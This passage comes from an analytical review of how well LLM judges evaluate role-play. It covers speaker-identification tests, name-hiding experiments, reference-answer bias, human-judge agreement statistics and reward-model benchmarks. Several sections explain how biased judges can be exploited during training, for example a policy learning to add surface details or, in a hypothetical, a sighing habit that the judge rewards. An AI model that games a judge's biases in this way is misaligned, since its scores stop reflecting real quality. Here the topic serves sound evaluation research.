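Reasoning models mostly did better than others. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 21 points, and QwQ-32B scored 54.0 per cent against 37.7 for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size. Zhou and colleagues conclude that judging role-play well depends on reasoning ability. But o3-mini, which is also a reasoning model, got only 41.7 per cent, and on the Expertise track it did worse than GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, beat QwQ-32B, so general ability probably matters too.

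Taking a majority vote over three or five answers made almost no difference, so most of the errors were consistent, not random. Worked examples helped more. Including five in the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the novels from 43.3 to 54.1 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of ByteDance's Doubao models that had extra training in playing characters, and both judged worse than the ordinary versions on every track, by between 2.4 and 15.8 points. The drop is surprising because ByteDance meant this training to help the models recognise social roles and infer identity during a conversation, as well as stay in character. The result is a good reason not to assume that a model that plays characters well will also judge them well. But ByteDance was training the models to play characters, so the result doesn't show that training a model specifically to judge would fail.

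### Following the tone and missing the clues

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the judges' mistakes with a scene from *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*. Harry thinks, "Why doesn't Ron understand how important this is?" and then complains aloud that nobody believes his suspicions. Someone answers that Harry is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. The possible speakers are Ron, Hermione, Ginny and Harry, and the right answer is Ron.

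A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75 per cent, Ginny 15 and Ron 10. Its explanation was that the speaker's caution and logic fitted Hermione, and that Ron is usually more reactive. Zhou and colleagues consider the case easy for a person, since Harry is thinking about Ron and the reply addresses Harry by name. That may be too strong, because Harry could be thinking about Ron while talking to Hermione, and the use of his name rules out only Harry. His thought is still a good hint that Ron is speaking, and Gemini's explanation does not mention it.

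Two of their other examples are plainer errors. In a scene from *Tom Sawyer*, Huckleberry Finn speaks to "Tom" and gets an answer. GPT-4o gave 60 per cent to Huckleberry Finn as the speaker of that answer, which would mean he was answering himself. In another Harry Potter scene, the unknown speaker recalls something that "Mr. Weasley" said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 85 per cent to Ron, on the grounds that he would naturally quote his father. But Ron would have called him Dad.

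This sort of mistake could matter in ordinary role-play scoring. Suppose Hobb's profile adds that the old man by the fire is his father. If the policy has Hobb see the old man and growl "Who's he?", the line sounds like Hobb but gets a basic fact of his life wrong. A judge that relies on tone would give it a high score.

### How hard are the items?

The scores would have been much higher on an ordinary sample of dialogue. Zhou and colleagues started with over 110,000 items and removed those with very short replies, such as "Exactly". They then removed every item where an earlier judge, Qwen-max, gave the true speaker a probability of more than 50 per cent and so had answered correctly. Qwen-max scored 36.1 per cent on the items that remained. If all the discarded items had been removed in the second step, Qwen-max would have been right on about 83 per cent of the original pool. The true figure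 is unknown because some items were removed for having short replies.

The filter also affects comparisons between models. It selects items that are hard for Qwen-max, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these are probably harder for other Qwen models than for models from other families. This may partly explain Qwen2.5-32B's low score, so the DeepSeek pair is somewhat better evidence that reasoning helps.

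Some items look faulty. One published example, from *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates, along with Uncle Tom, who comes from a different novel. Another, from *A Storm of Swords*, lists Tywin Lannister twice and marks him as the right answer, but according to the accompanying explanation, the speaker is Tyrion.

The method could easily produce such duplicates, because the profile most similar to a character's may be a second profile of the same character. If the true speaker appears twice, a good judge will split its probability evenly between the two entries, so neither gets more than 50 per cent and the filter keeps the item. Zhou and colleagues don't say how common this is.

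The human results suggest that faulty items aren't very common, at least among the novels. Twenty students each answered fifty items that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Such a sample should contain a higher share of faulty items than the full test, yet the students got 93 per cent of the 45 literary items right. They got only 60 per cent right on the Chinese screenplay items, but there were just three of those.

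The 22-point gap between people and Gemini is only a rough guide, because people did not answer a random sample of items. Zhou and colleagues gave them items that were hard for a strong model, and so regard the comparison as conservative. It would be if the same items were hard for people and models. But an item that DeepSeek-R1 gets confidently wrong may combine a misleading tone with a clear clue, as in the *Tom Sawyer* scene, while an item on which it is uncertain may be ambiguous to anyone.

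Two turns also give a model very little evidence of who is speaking. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) tested how well models name speakers when they can also read the surrounding narration, using more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels. Llama 3 8B, a far weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 89.8 per cent right. Many of the quotations come with a name or a "she said", but Llama still got 81.8 per cent right on those without either. A small model trained for this got 94.5 per cent right overall, so training does help when it matches the task.

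Michel and colleagues didn't filter for difficulty, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more context from that of easier items. It does show that a low score on PersonaEval doesn't mean a model is generally unable to follow who is speaking in a novel.

People also depend on context. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a judge sees one speaker's turns and must pick that person's biography from three. The judge is a model, partly because people had done poorly at similar tasks in earlier work. The clues that Zhou and colleagues consider easy for people, such as who calls whom "Dad", often depend on knowing who else is in the conversation.

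### Does a judge need to name the speaker?

A judge scoring role-play normally knows who is speaking, because the prompt includes the character's name and profile. The two tasks are related by Bayes' rule:

P(character | line) ∝ P(line | character) × P(character)

Naming the speaker requires estimating P(character | line), the probability of each character given the line. Judging fidelity is closer to estimating P(line | character), how likely this character would be to say the line. A judge can be good at judging fidelity and still fail to name the speaker if several characters would say much the same thing.

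Suppose Hobb has a sister, Marta, who is just as curt and runs the inn on market days. Either of them could say "Two silver. Pay now. You're gone at dawn." The best possible answer is a 50 per cent probability for each, so a judge that had to name one speaker would be wrong half the time. It could still be certain that the line suits Hobb. A judge can also identify the speaker without being able to assess the quality of the acting. "Hobb's the name, and I'm just thrilled to meet you!" is easy to attribute because it includes his name, but it is terrible acting because Hobb is curt.

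Identifying speakers is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging a portrayal, so a score of 68.8 per cent doesn't mean that a judge is wrong about 31 per cent of role-play replies. Judges also sometimes let tone outweigh facts about who knows whom. This finding is more useful than the score, because judges need those facts even when they know the speaker's name.

A closer test would reverse the question by giving the judge Hobb's profile and two lines for the same moment, one that the novelist wrote for him and one adapted from another character, and asking which suits him better. The novelist's line would count as the correct answer, though the adapted line might occasionally suit him better.

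### Hiding the name from the actor

A model playing a famous character such as Harry Potter may do well by recalling the books from its training data instead of using the profile. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) tested this by replacing the character's name with "anonymous character" throughout the prompt. Three models played each part with and without the name.

On CharacterEval, the Chinese benchmark with its own reward model, they compared average scores for character consistency on a scale from 1 to 5:

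| Actor | With name | Without name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini compared the two versions of each reply in both orders, and the versions written with the name won more often. Peng and Chen conclude that the models' memory of famous characters may have improved earlier benchmark results.

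The CharacterEval scores offer only limited support for this. If GPT-4o lost access to what it remembered, its knowledge scores should have fallen the most. They fell by 0.04 to 0.05 points, and none of those changes was significant. The score for the character's behaviour fell much more, from 2.839 to 2.607.

Another result suggests a different explanation for that fall. When Peng and Chen told GPT-4o the hidden character's personality type, such as INTJ, its behaviour score rose from 2.541 to as much as 3.337 on a subset of characters. That gain is over three times the loss from hiding names. They note that replies written with a personality type were more vivid and included more actions. The reward model may therefore be responding partly to stage directions, and GPT-4o might write fewer of these for a character without a name.

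On the other hand, the experiment may underestimate the role of memory, because Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character being played. A model playing an anonymous boy whose friends are Ron and Hermione can probably guess who he is, as they acknowledge. In one of their examples, the anonymous character still talks about Potter, Longbottom and Gryffindor.

### Hiding the name from the judge

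In a conference poster, Peng and Chen ask how prior knowledge of characters biases evaluation. Their experiment tests this only for the actor, because they restored the real names before scoring, so the reward model and GPT-4o-mini saw those names in both conditions. A judge was probably trained on the same books, and what it remembers could separately affect its scores.

A judge's memory of the original stories could help it catch mistakes. If a model playing Sherlock Holmes mentions his rooms in Paris, a judge that knows the stories can tell this is wrong even if the profile doesn't give his address. But memory could also hurt if the judge compares the reply with the famous Holmes instead of the one in the profile. This is a realistic problem because users often change characters on purpose.

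To test whether names matter, a researcher could write a profile of an older Sherlock Holmes who is chatty, sentimental and hopeless at chemistry. One reply would fit this profile and the other would fit the Holmes of the original stories. The judge would compare the two replies twice, once with the real names and once with Holmes renamed Edmund Pell and with Watson, Baker Street and other giveaways changed. Nothing else in the replies would change.

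If the judge picked the chatty reply 90 per cent of the time for Pell but 60 per cent for Holmes, its memory of Holmes would be overriding the profile. Renaming an invented character such as Hobb would serve as a control, since a new name should not change the judge's choices. The researcher should also ask the judge to identify Pell, because the test doesn't work if the judge still recognises him as Holmes.

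If the judge just gave higher scores to famous characters, the bonus would cancel in group-relative training, but a preference for familiar details wouldn't. A policy playing Sherlock Holmes would learn to mention the violin and the pipe whatever the profile said.

There is some evidence that a model can read a book without relying mainly on its memory of it. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) tested whether Llama 3 named speakers more accurately in novels it had memorised. On one measure of memorisation, the correlation with accuracy was 0.34 in one comparison and close to zero in two others. But a model could rely on memory more or less when scoring a performance than when naming a speaker.

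The judge knows too little about obscure people. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which is about imitating social media influencers, therefore gives the judge a selection of documents about the person. The selection is separate from the examples the actor sees, so the actor can't score well just by copying those examples.

### When background material misleads

Giving a judge a reference answer can make it more accurate on ordinary replies but less accurate on replies edited to resemble the reference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested this on 1,056 pairs of replies to general requests, such as open questions and coding. A reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2 to 74.0 per cent. They then had a model edit the worse reply in each pair to look more like the reference without fixing its faults. On these edited pairs, the reference lowered accuracy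 from 59.7 to 58.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 64.3 to 59.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Li and colleagues also tested role-play, using scenes from CoSER. The judge had the original scene from the novel, background on the characters and CoSER's rubric. A model made small edits to the scene being judged, and they counted how often the score rose by at least ten points. The table gives the percentages for two kinds of edit. One copied surface details from the original scene, such as props and mannerisms. The other made characters act out stereotypes drawn from their profiles, even where these didn't suit the moment.

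| Judge | No edit | Surface details | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| QwQ-32B | 15 | 33 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 30 | 20 |

The "no edit" column matters because scores sometimes rose by ten points even when the scene was unchanged, presumably through noise. In role-play, surface details had a large effect on the two reasoning judges, a smaller one on DeepSeek-V3 and none on the other two. Stereotypes had little effect on any of them. Li and colleagues conclude that added material heavily influences all the judges, but the role-play results support a narrower conclusion.

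Adding key events from the original scene had the largest effect, raising the score in 45 per cent of cases for QwQ-32B and 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues call this "solution fixation", but it is partly a result of CoSER's rubric, under which characters lose points for reacting differently than they do in the original.

In its written reasoning on a scene between Katniss and President Snow from *The Hunger Games* series, one judge deducted the most points for Katniss asking questions and arguing, because she hardly speaks in the novel. It also marked Snow down for a play on words because he is more straightforward in the original. Similarly, if Hobb says "No rooms. Try the stable" in the novel, a judge comparing scenes could deduct points from "Two silver. Pay now. You're gone at dawn" because it offers a room, though both lines suit him.

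Reasoning judges were usually better at working out who was speaking on PersonaEval, but here they were more easily swayed by a reply's resemblance to the reference. A long chain of reasoning gives a judge more room to check a reply against the original line by line. Whether reasoning helps may therefore depend on what the judge has to compare the reply with.

In Li and colleagues' tests on dialogues with up to twenty separate faults, a judge that scored every dimension together never found more than about fifteen. Scoring one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. In group-relative training, a false fault counted in every reply would cancel out, but a judge that finds at most about fifteen could give replies with sixteen and twenty faults the same score.

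None of these experiments varied profile length, and the stereotype edits, which came closest to exploiting a profile's contents, had little effect. The risk from long profiles is therefore an inference from the results on references. Suppose Hobb's profile is five pages long and mentions his late wife, his bad knee and the fire that destroyed the first inn. A judge that checks for matches with the profile could reward a reply that mentions all three, although Hobb would never tell them to a stranger who had only asked for a room. A developer could test for this by adding irrelevant facts to the profile and seeing whether replies that recite them score higher.

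Pointing the judge to the relevant lines may not solve the problem. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PersEvalBench*, tested newer judges, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, on an assistant task that also depends on a long background text. Each of 403 scenarios had a conversation history, a good reply and a reply with one planted mistake in how it used what the user had said. When the mistake was neglecting something that mattered, people recognised it 94.4 per cent of the time and the best judge 63.9 per cent, on the same subset. The judges often noticed a mistake but misidentified it, labelling 26.6 per cent of these replies as using information that should not apply.

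Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly. Liu and colleagues infer that deciding how the information should affect the reply is harder than finding it. Role-play raises the same difficulty whenever events in the story change a character's situation. According to his profile, Hobb wants strangers gone by morning, but if a traveller has just pulled Hobb's son out of a snowdrift, the judge has to decide whether that still applies to this traveller.

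## How far judges agree with human readers of role-play

Role-play has no answer key, so the only way to check a judge's verdict is to ask people. Researchers show the same replies to a judge and to human readers, then count how often both pick the same winner or measure how closely their scores match. Reported agreement ranges from slightly worse than chance to perfect. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose the replies and measured agreement.

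### Pairs that readers could settle

RoleRMBench, the test by Ding and colleagues, scores judges separately on each of the seven abilities it covers. Each item has a profile, a dialogue and two possible next replies, and the judge has to pick the one readers preferred.

The items come from four existing role-play datasets, including CoSER and CharacterEval. Where a dataset had no pairs, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote an alternative to the original line. It also rephrased the original, which usually came from a novel or script, so that judges couldn't pick the winner by its source. It then removed unsuitable pairs, such as "scene change" items in which the scene never changed. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language processing compared the two lines in each remaining pair and dropped every pair without a clear winner.

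Of the 1,000 pairs in the batch mentioned earlier, 172 survived, and the automatic filter removed 287. The filter seems to have lost little of value, since a review of 150 rejected pairs found only three that might have been suitable. Rephrasing made a bigger difference, reducing the annotators' disagreement rate from 14.2 per cent on the raw pairs to 2.8 per cent on the rephrased ones. Ding and colleagues call the disagreements on the raw pairs misjudgements and blame them on human-written lines looking less polished than the model's. But some readers may just have preferred the polished line. Rephrasing could also remove part of a character's voice, which a judge of role-play ought to notice.

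Still, these labels are about as clean as labels for role-play can be, so disagreement among readers can't explain many of the judges' errors. The table shows, for seven of the judges, the percentage of pairs on which each agreed with the readers. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Judge | Average | Narrative | Scene changes | Role consistency | Instructions | Safety | Coherence | Attractiveness |
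|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70.58 | 70 | 73 | 68 | 76 | 66 | 68 | 75 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.07 | 65 | 76 | 68 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 69.12 | 67 | 68 | 67 | 71 | 79 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 67.55 | 69 | 66 | 66 | 82 | 60 | 67 | 63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.24 | 69 | 63 | 65 | 75 | 61 | 63 | 62 |
| CharacterRM | 61.11 | 59 | 67 | 56 | 72 | 53 | 65 | 56 |
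| OffsetBias-RM | 47.17 | 44 | 50 | 39 | 32 | 69 | 49 | 46 |

Ding and colleagues report that the best reward models scored 10 to 15 points lower on role-play than on factual and safety benchmarks. RoleRM, a reward model that they trained on role-play preferences, scored 88.32, which shows that readers' choices follow a pattern a model can learn.

The differences among the top four judges mean very little. The unrounded percentages fit categories of 50 to 71 pairs, or 431 pairs in all (70.37 per cent on narrative, for instance, is 38 out of 54), so the 172 pairs above can only be part of the benchmark. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

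√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 points either way for the smallest category, 11 for the largest, and 4.4 for the average of all seven. GPT-5 is generally a much stronger model than GPT-4o, but these results give no sign that it judges role-play better. Several printed averages also differ slightly from the mean of their seven categories. By that mean, the Skywork model would be narrowly first.

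Ding and colleagues single out narrative as the area of sharpest decline, but role consistency looks at least as hard. The 17 existing reward models they tested averaged about 57 per cent accuracy on role consistency and 60 per cent on narrative, though with so few pairs the order could easily be due to chance. Most of these models were not much better than guessing at recognising when a response stays in character, which is the basic requirement of role-play.

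The prompted judges, such as GPT-5, had two advantages. Their prompt listed the seven abilities, and the table gives the higher of their two results, one from choosing a winner in each pair and one from scoring each reply alone. However, when a judge changed its choice after the replies swapped places, the verdict became a tie, and the percentages imply that a tie counted as half a point. A judge that did this on 30 per cent of pairs and was right on 80 per cent of the others would score 71 per cent. Position bias may therefore explain some of the apparent lack of judgement.

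CharacterRM, though made for role-play, did worse than ten of the sixteen general-purpose reward models. English dialogue may put it at a disadvantage, since CharacterEval is in Chinese. But its 56 per cent on role consistency is still a reason to doubt small differences in CharacterEval scores, including those in the experiment that hid characters' names.

### The reward model trained to resist bias

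OffsetBias-RM, a reward model trained on data meant to counteract known biases of judges, came last. This doesn't necessarily mean that removing bias makes a model a poor judge of role-play, or that the training failed.

The average of 47.17 is within sampling error of 50, so the model may be no worse than chance overall. It got 41 of 59 safety pairs right, which would be very unlikely by chance, but only 16 of 50 pairs on following instructions. A score that far from 25 would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time in a single category, but it is more likely to occur in at least one of seven. The model may have learned something about safety that carries over to role-play and something about instructions that doesn't.

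Finding out whether the debiasing caused the low score would require testing the same model trained without the special data. The closest comparison in the table, with other reward models of similar size, is weak. One of them, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, scored 47.42, and it was designed to predict a spread of possible rewards, not to resist bias. So a score in the forties isn't unique to debiased models.

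OffsetBias-RM's score shows that resistance to a list of biases found on assistant tasks isn't enough to make a model a good judge of characters. The score doesn't show that the model is biased, because a judge could be indifferent to length and still fail to recognize whether a line sounds like Hobb.

### When all five readers agree

Ye and colleagues tested three judges on 200 pairs of whole multi-turn dialogues, the two in each pair sharing a scenario. Five people labelled every pair, and the majority decided the winner. On pairs where all five agreed, the best judge, DeepSeek-R1, picked the same winner 73.9 per cent of the time. All three judges did worse on pairs that divided the readers more.

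The researchers conclude that the judges are generally consistent with people, and they chose DeepSeek-R1 as the judge for their own benchmark. The decline on disputed pairs is expected, because readers reached no consensus for a judge to match. But the 73.9 per cent comes from pairs on which readers were unanimous, and the judge was still wrong on about a quarter of them. Chance unanimity explains very little of this, since five readers choosing at random would all agree on only one pair in sixteen.

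The error is reported with a decimal, but its size is not known that precisely. If half of the 200 pairs were unanimous, the margin of error would be almost 9 points either way. Position bias may also have caused some of the mistakes.

### Kappa, and how much readers agree

In a separate evaluation, Ye and colleagues had three graduate students compare conversations by different models, choosing A, B or a tie. The students' agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.473. *Kappa* corrects raw agreement for the matches that would occur by chance:

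κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that two readers each prefer a warm innkeeper in 80 per cent of scenes. If they chose independently, they would still agree 68 per cent of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 74 per cent, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If each had preferred the warm innkeeper in half the scenes, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 74 per cent would give a kappa of 0.48.

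Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more by averaging over all pairs. A value of 0.473 means that two of the students would agree about 65 per cent of the time if A, B and ties were equally common, or about 74 per cent if A and B were equally common and nobody chose a tie. The team discarded conversations that received three different answers, so if it calculated kappa afterwards, agreement across all the conversations was lower.

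CPO, the training method the paper proposes, also won by a smaller margin when the students judged than when DeepSeek-R1 did. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to variation in the students' tastes. Random variation does pull win rates towards 50 per cent, but the same gap would appear if DeepSeek-R1 overrated some habit of the trained model. A low kappa doesn't show which explanation is right, because careless readers and readers with different tastes can both produce one.

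Disagreement among readers also limits how often any judge can agree with them. If 73 readers in 100 prefer Hobb's terse reply, a judge that always picks it will match a randomly chosen reader 73 per cent of the time, while two randomly chosen readers will match each other only 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A judge can therefore agree with readers more often than they agree with each other just by picking the reply that most of them prefer.

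*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) found this pattern with two newer judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini. The judges and paid annotators compared 175 pairs of dialogues for satisfaction. On average, a judge matched an annotator in 59.0 per cent of ratings, while two annotators matched each other in 47.4 per cent. Ties explain part of the disagreement, because annotators declared a tie in 22 per cent of ratings and the judges hardly ever did. Without ties, agreement was 76.3 per cent between judges and annotators and 65.1 per cent between annotators.

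It is possible to work out roughly how close those judges came to the limit. If two readers agree on a two-way choice with probability a, no judge can match individual readers more often than

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a at 0.651, the limit is 77.5 per cent, so 76.3 per cent is close to the best score that the annotators' disagreements allow. Only two people rated each pair, so this estimate is imprecise, and the true limit could be anywhere from the high sixties to the mid-eighties. Rating satisfaction with a task dialogue also differs from judging whether Hobb is in character. For role-play itself, disagreement among readers is a much weaker explanation for the judges' errors, because DeepSeek-R1's 73.9 per cent and the scores of about 70 on RoleRMBench both come from pairs that readers were able to decide.

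### Wide gaps in quality

Other researchers report much better agreement. The RoleRMBench paper cites earlier work in which GPT-4o's ratings of long role-play conversations were 85 to 90 per cent similar to people's. On RoleRMBench itself, GPT-4o chose the response that human readers preferred in only 69 per cent of pairs.

*EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable figures for role-play. It describes a system that continues the story of a novel. A language model plays the characters and updates their profiles as events change them, while another part of the system keeps track of the world. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of three human annotators. The model and the majority agreed in 90 to 100 per cent of cases on the six measures of how well a model handles the characters, and in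 81.7 to 100 per cent on the four measures of the world.

However, this comparison used two pairs of models whose scores were far apart. The judge's average character scores were 94.97 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78.92 for GPT-5-Chat in one pair, and 82.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67.65 for GPT-4o in the other. The annotators and the judge also read whole simulations of up to 20 scenes, with up to 50 turns each, so a difference in quality had many chances to appear.

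In the published scores for fidelity to the profile, Claude Opus averaged 97.81 with a standard deviation of 1.92, and GPT-5-Chat averaged 80.73 with a standard deviation of 5.60. If the scores follow a normal curve and vary independently, Opus would score higher in more than 99 per cent of comparisons. A program that always picked Opus would then agree with the judge almost perfectly, and it would also agree with the readers if they nearly always preferred Opus. If two raters each pick Opus 95 per cent of the time, they will agree 90.5 per cent of the time by chance alone.

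The check has some value because the judge and the winning model both belong to the Claude family, which made self-preference a real worry. The readers' verdicts suggest that Opus deserved to win, but don't show that it deserved to win by 16 points. The annotators also worked from the same detailed criteria as the judge, with an instruction not to prefer longer outputs. Zong and colleagues therefore tested whether a judge applies a rubric much as people do, which is easier than predicting what readers would like without one.

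A judge that does well on such pairs may do much worse in training, where the replies are closer in quality. For example, a judge's scores might equal true quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If it scored replies from many models, whose quality had a standard deviation of 2 points, its scores would have a correlation of 0.89 with true quality. If it scored replies from a single policy, whose quality had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation would drop to 0.45, even though the judge's error was the same size.

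### Correlations and averages

The murder-mystery study also seems at first to show that judges agree well with human readers. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a party game in which one player is secretly the murderer. Players introduce themselves in character and question each other about the clues. Three judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rated the role-playing out of ten, and the researchers compared their average ratings with human ratings on 100 items.

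For role-playing, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings, compared with 0.71 for explanations of the murder, where the judges had a reference answer. The judges also agreed with each other less on role-playing (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47) than on the explanations (0.58). The researchers describe the judges as stable, consistent and aligned with people.

A correlation of 0.62 sounds unlike the 70 per cent accuracy on RoleRMBench, but the two are close. If judge and human scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that they put two random replies in the same order is

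1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.62 gives about 71 per cent. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but adjusting for rank correlation adds less than a percentage point. So the murder-mystery result is roughly what we would expect from the less favourable studies, and looks different mostly because it is reported in different units.

Averaging three judges' ratings also improved agreement with people. The judges' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.72. Given these correlations, a typical single judge's correlation with people is about 0.55 by a rough calculation, which means the judge would put about 69 per cent of pairs in the same order as people.

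Zhong and colleagues also report that the judges' average score was within about two points of the human rating for 86 per cent of items. Two points is a wide margin on a ten-point scale. If people rated nearly every performance between 5 and 9, a judge that gave every performance a 7 would nearly always fall within that margin, but its scores would be useless for training.

Averaging over replies raises agreement even more than averaging over judges. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations about programming, a judge and human raters scored 30 dialogues for each of twelve systems. On the coherence of individual dialogues, the judge and the raters had a weighted kappa of 0.51, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But among pairs of systems that people rated significantly differently, the judge put 84.3 per cent in the same order as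 people did.

Averaging over many comparisons, like repeated votes by one judge, reduces random errors but not bias. A judge that picks the better of two dialogues only 65 per cent of the time would identify the better system about 95 per cent of the time from 30 independent comparisons. Agreement on single replies counts both kinds of error together, so a noisy judge can look worse than a biased one that would do more harm in training.

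### Newer judges

The newest judge in RoleRMBench is GPT-5, from August 2025. Studies from 2026 use later models, and some report better results, but they also address different questions.

*From Facts to Insights* (2026), a paper on giving role-playing models a memory, compared GPT-5.1 with two annotators on 200 queries. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.82 and 0.84, and the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 would put about 81 per cent of pairs in the same order as a person, and the two people would agree on about 84 per cent. This gap of about three points is much smaller than in the older studies. The 200 queries may have included replies of very different quality, which would raise all three correlations.

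The same paper reports over 99 per cent agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. This seems to refer to average scores, which differed by less than 0.04 on every dimension. Two judges can have the same average score and still disagree about individual replies. For example, if one judge gives Hobb's two replies 3 and 5 and the other gives them 5 and 3, both average 4, but the judges pick different winners.

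Judges agree best with people when the question is concrete. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) tested whether voice models kept to an assigned role, to be answered "yes", "partly" or "no". It compared two judges, one of them Claude Sonnet 5, with five human experts on 140 performances, and agreement ranged from 85.0 to 91.4 per cent. A judge can answer such a question by detecting that a model swapped roles with its partner. Training usually poses a different problem, which is to choose the better of two faithful performances.

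In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people applied the judge's checklist to 100 pairs of outputs from models with assigned personas. The judge's agreement with them was 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700, while their agreement with each other was a kappa of 0.619. So the judge agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with one another. Agreement was lowest on style, where the people also disagreed. They also differed over how strictly a model must keep to its earlier commitments.

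In one study of simulated patients, human readers barely agreed with each other. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) had models play patients for medical students practising for clinical exams. Two people rated each of twelve dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.13 for naturalness and slightly negative for the other two. A value near zero means that raters agree no better than chance.

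The judge's coherence scores nevertheless had a statistically significant correlation of 0.76 with the average human score. If two people's ratings of coherence have nothing in common, their average contains almost no information about coherence for a judge to match. Chance is the most likely explanation, since there were only twelve dialogues and several correlations to choose from. GPT-4o-mini did better on a checklist for the exam itself. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.41 with human scores over 67 dialogues, and 0.85 when the researchers left out stations that involved analysing documents.

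### What agreement leaves out

Even a reliable agreement rate doesn't show which biases a judge has. The two reward models that differed widely in the earlier handicap test for length agreed with readers of role-play almost equally often. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed on 64.17 per cent of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which was easier to fool with length, agreed on 65.06 per cent.

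Agreement also depends on the mix of pairs in the test. Suppose a judge agrees with human readers on 90 per cent of pairs in which they prefer the longer reply and 50 per cent of pairs in which they prefer the shorter one. If the two kinds are equally common, overall agreement is 70 per cent. If readers prefer the longer reply in four pairs out of five, it rises to 82 per cent, though the judge has not changed. Researchers could expose this bias by reporting the two kinds separately, using the replies and labels they already have. They could do the same for stage directions, polite characters or famous names.

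Splitting the results works only if the readers don't share the bias. If readers also favour long replies when they are tired or in a hurry, a biased judge will agree with them more than an unbiased one would. Readers who take their time and have clear instructions are a better standard, though their verdicts may be less like those of people who role-play for fun.

High agreement can also hide an error that is rare in the test but becomes common in training. A hypothetical judge might choose the same reply as readers in every pair, except that it always prefers a reply in which the character sighs to one in which he doesn't. If 10 per cent of replies contain a sigh, and sighs are unrelated to quality, 18 per cent of pairs will have a sigh in exactly one reply. The judge will be wrong about half of those, so it will agree with readers on 91 per cent of all pairs, which is higher than almost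 any figure reported for role-play.

Training with this judge makes Hobb sigh more often, whereas the same number of random mistakes would not push the policy towards any particular habit. By the time half of his replies contain a sigh, the judge's agreement with readers has fallen to 75 per cent. Once they all do, the bias no longer affects the judge's choices between new replies, and agreement on those pairs is 100 per cent. A developer who checked the judge only before and after training would see an improvement. To catch the problem, the developer would have to ask readers to compare Hobb's new replies with those from before training, because the judge would choose the reply with a sigh in every such pair.

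## What models learn when a judge supplies the reward

Several research groups have trained models on judges' scores and recorded the habits the models picked up. Most of this work used everyday conversation, medical questions or general requests, but two groups trained models to play characters.

### Everyday conversation

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to read a conversation up to a certain turn and write what a person would say next. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a set of about 13,000 short written dialogues on subjects such as work, school and leisure. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, served as both the policy (the model being trained) and the judge.

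Unlike most role-play judges, this one was given a reference answer, the turn that a person had written. It gave the policy's reply one score for similarity in meaning and another for completeness, which is how much of the information in the person's turn the reply contained. Each score ran from 0 to 1, so the highest reward was 2. Training used GRPO with groups of sixteen replies. In one run the policy replied straight away, and in another it wrote some reasoning first.

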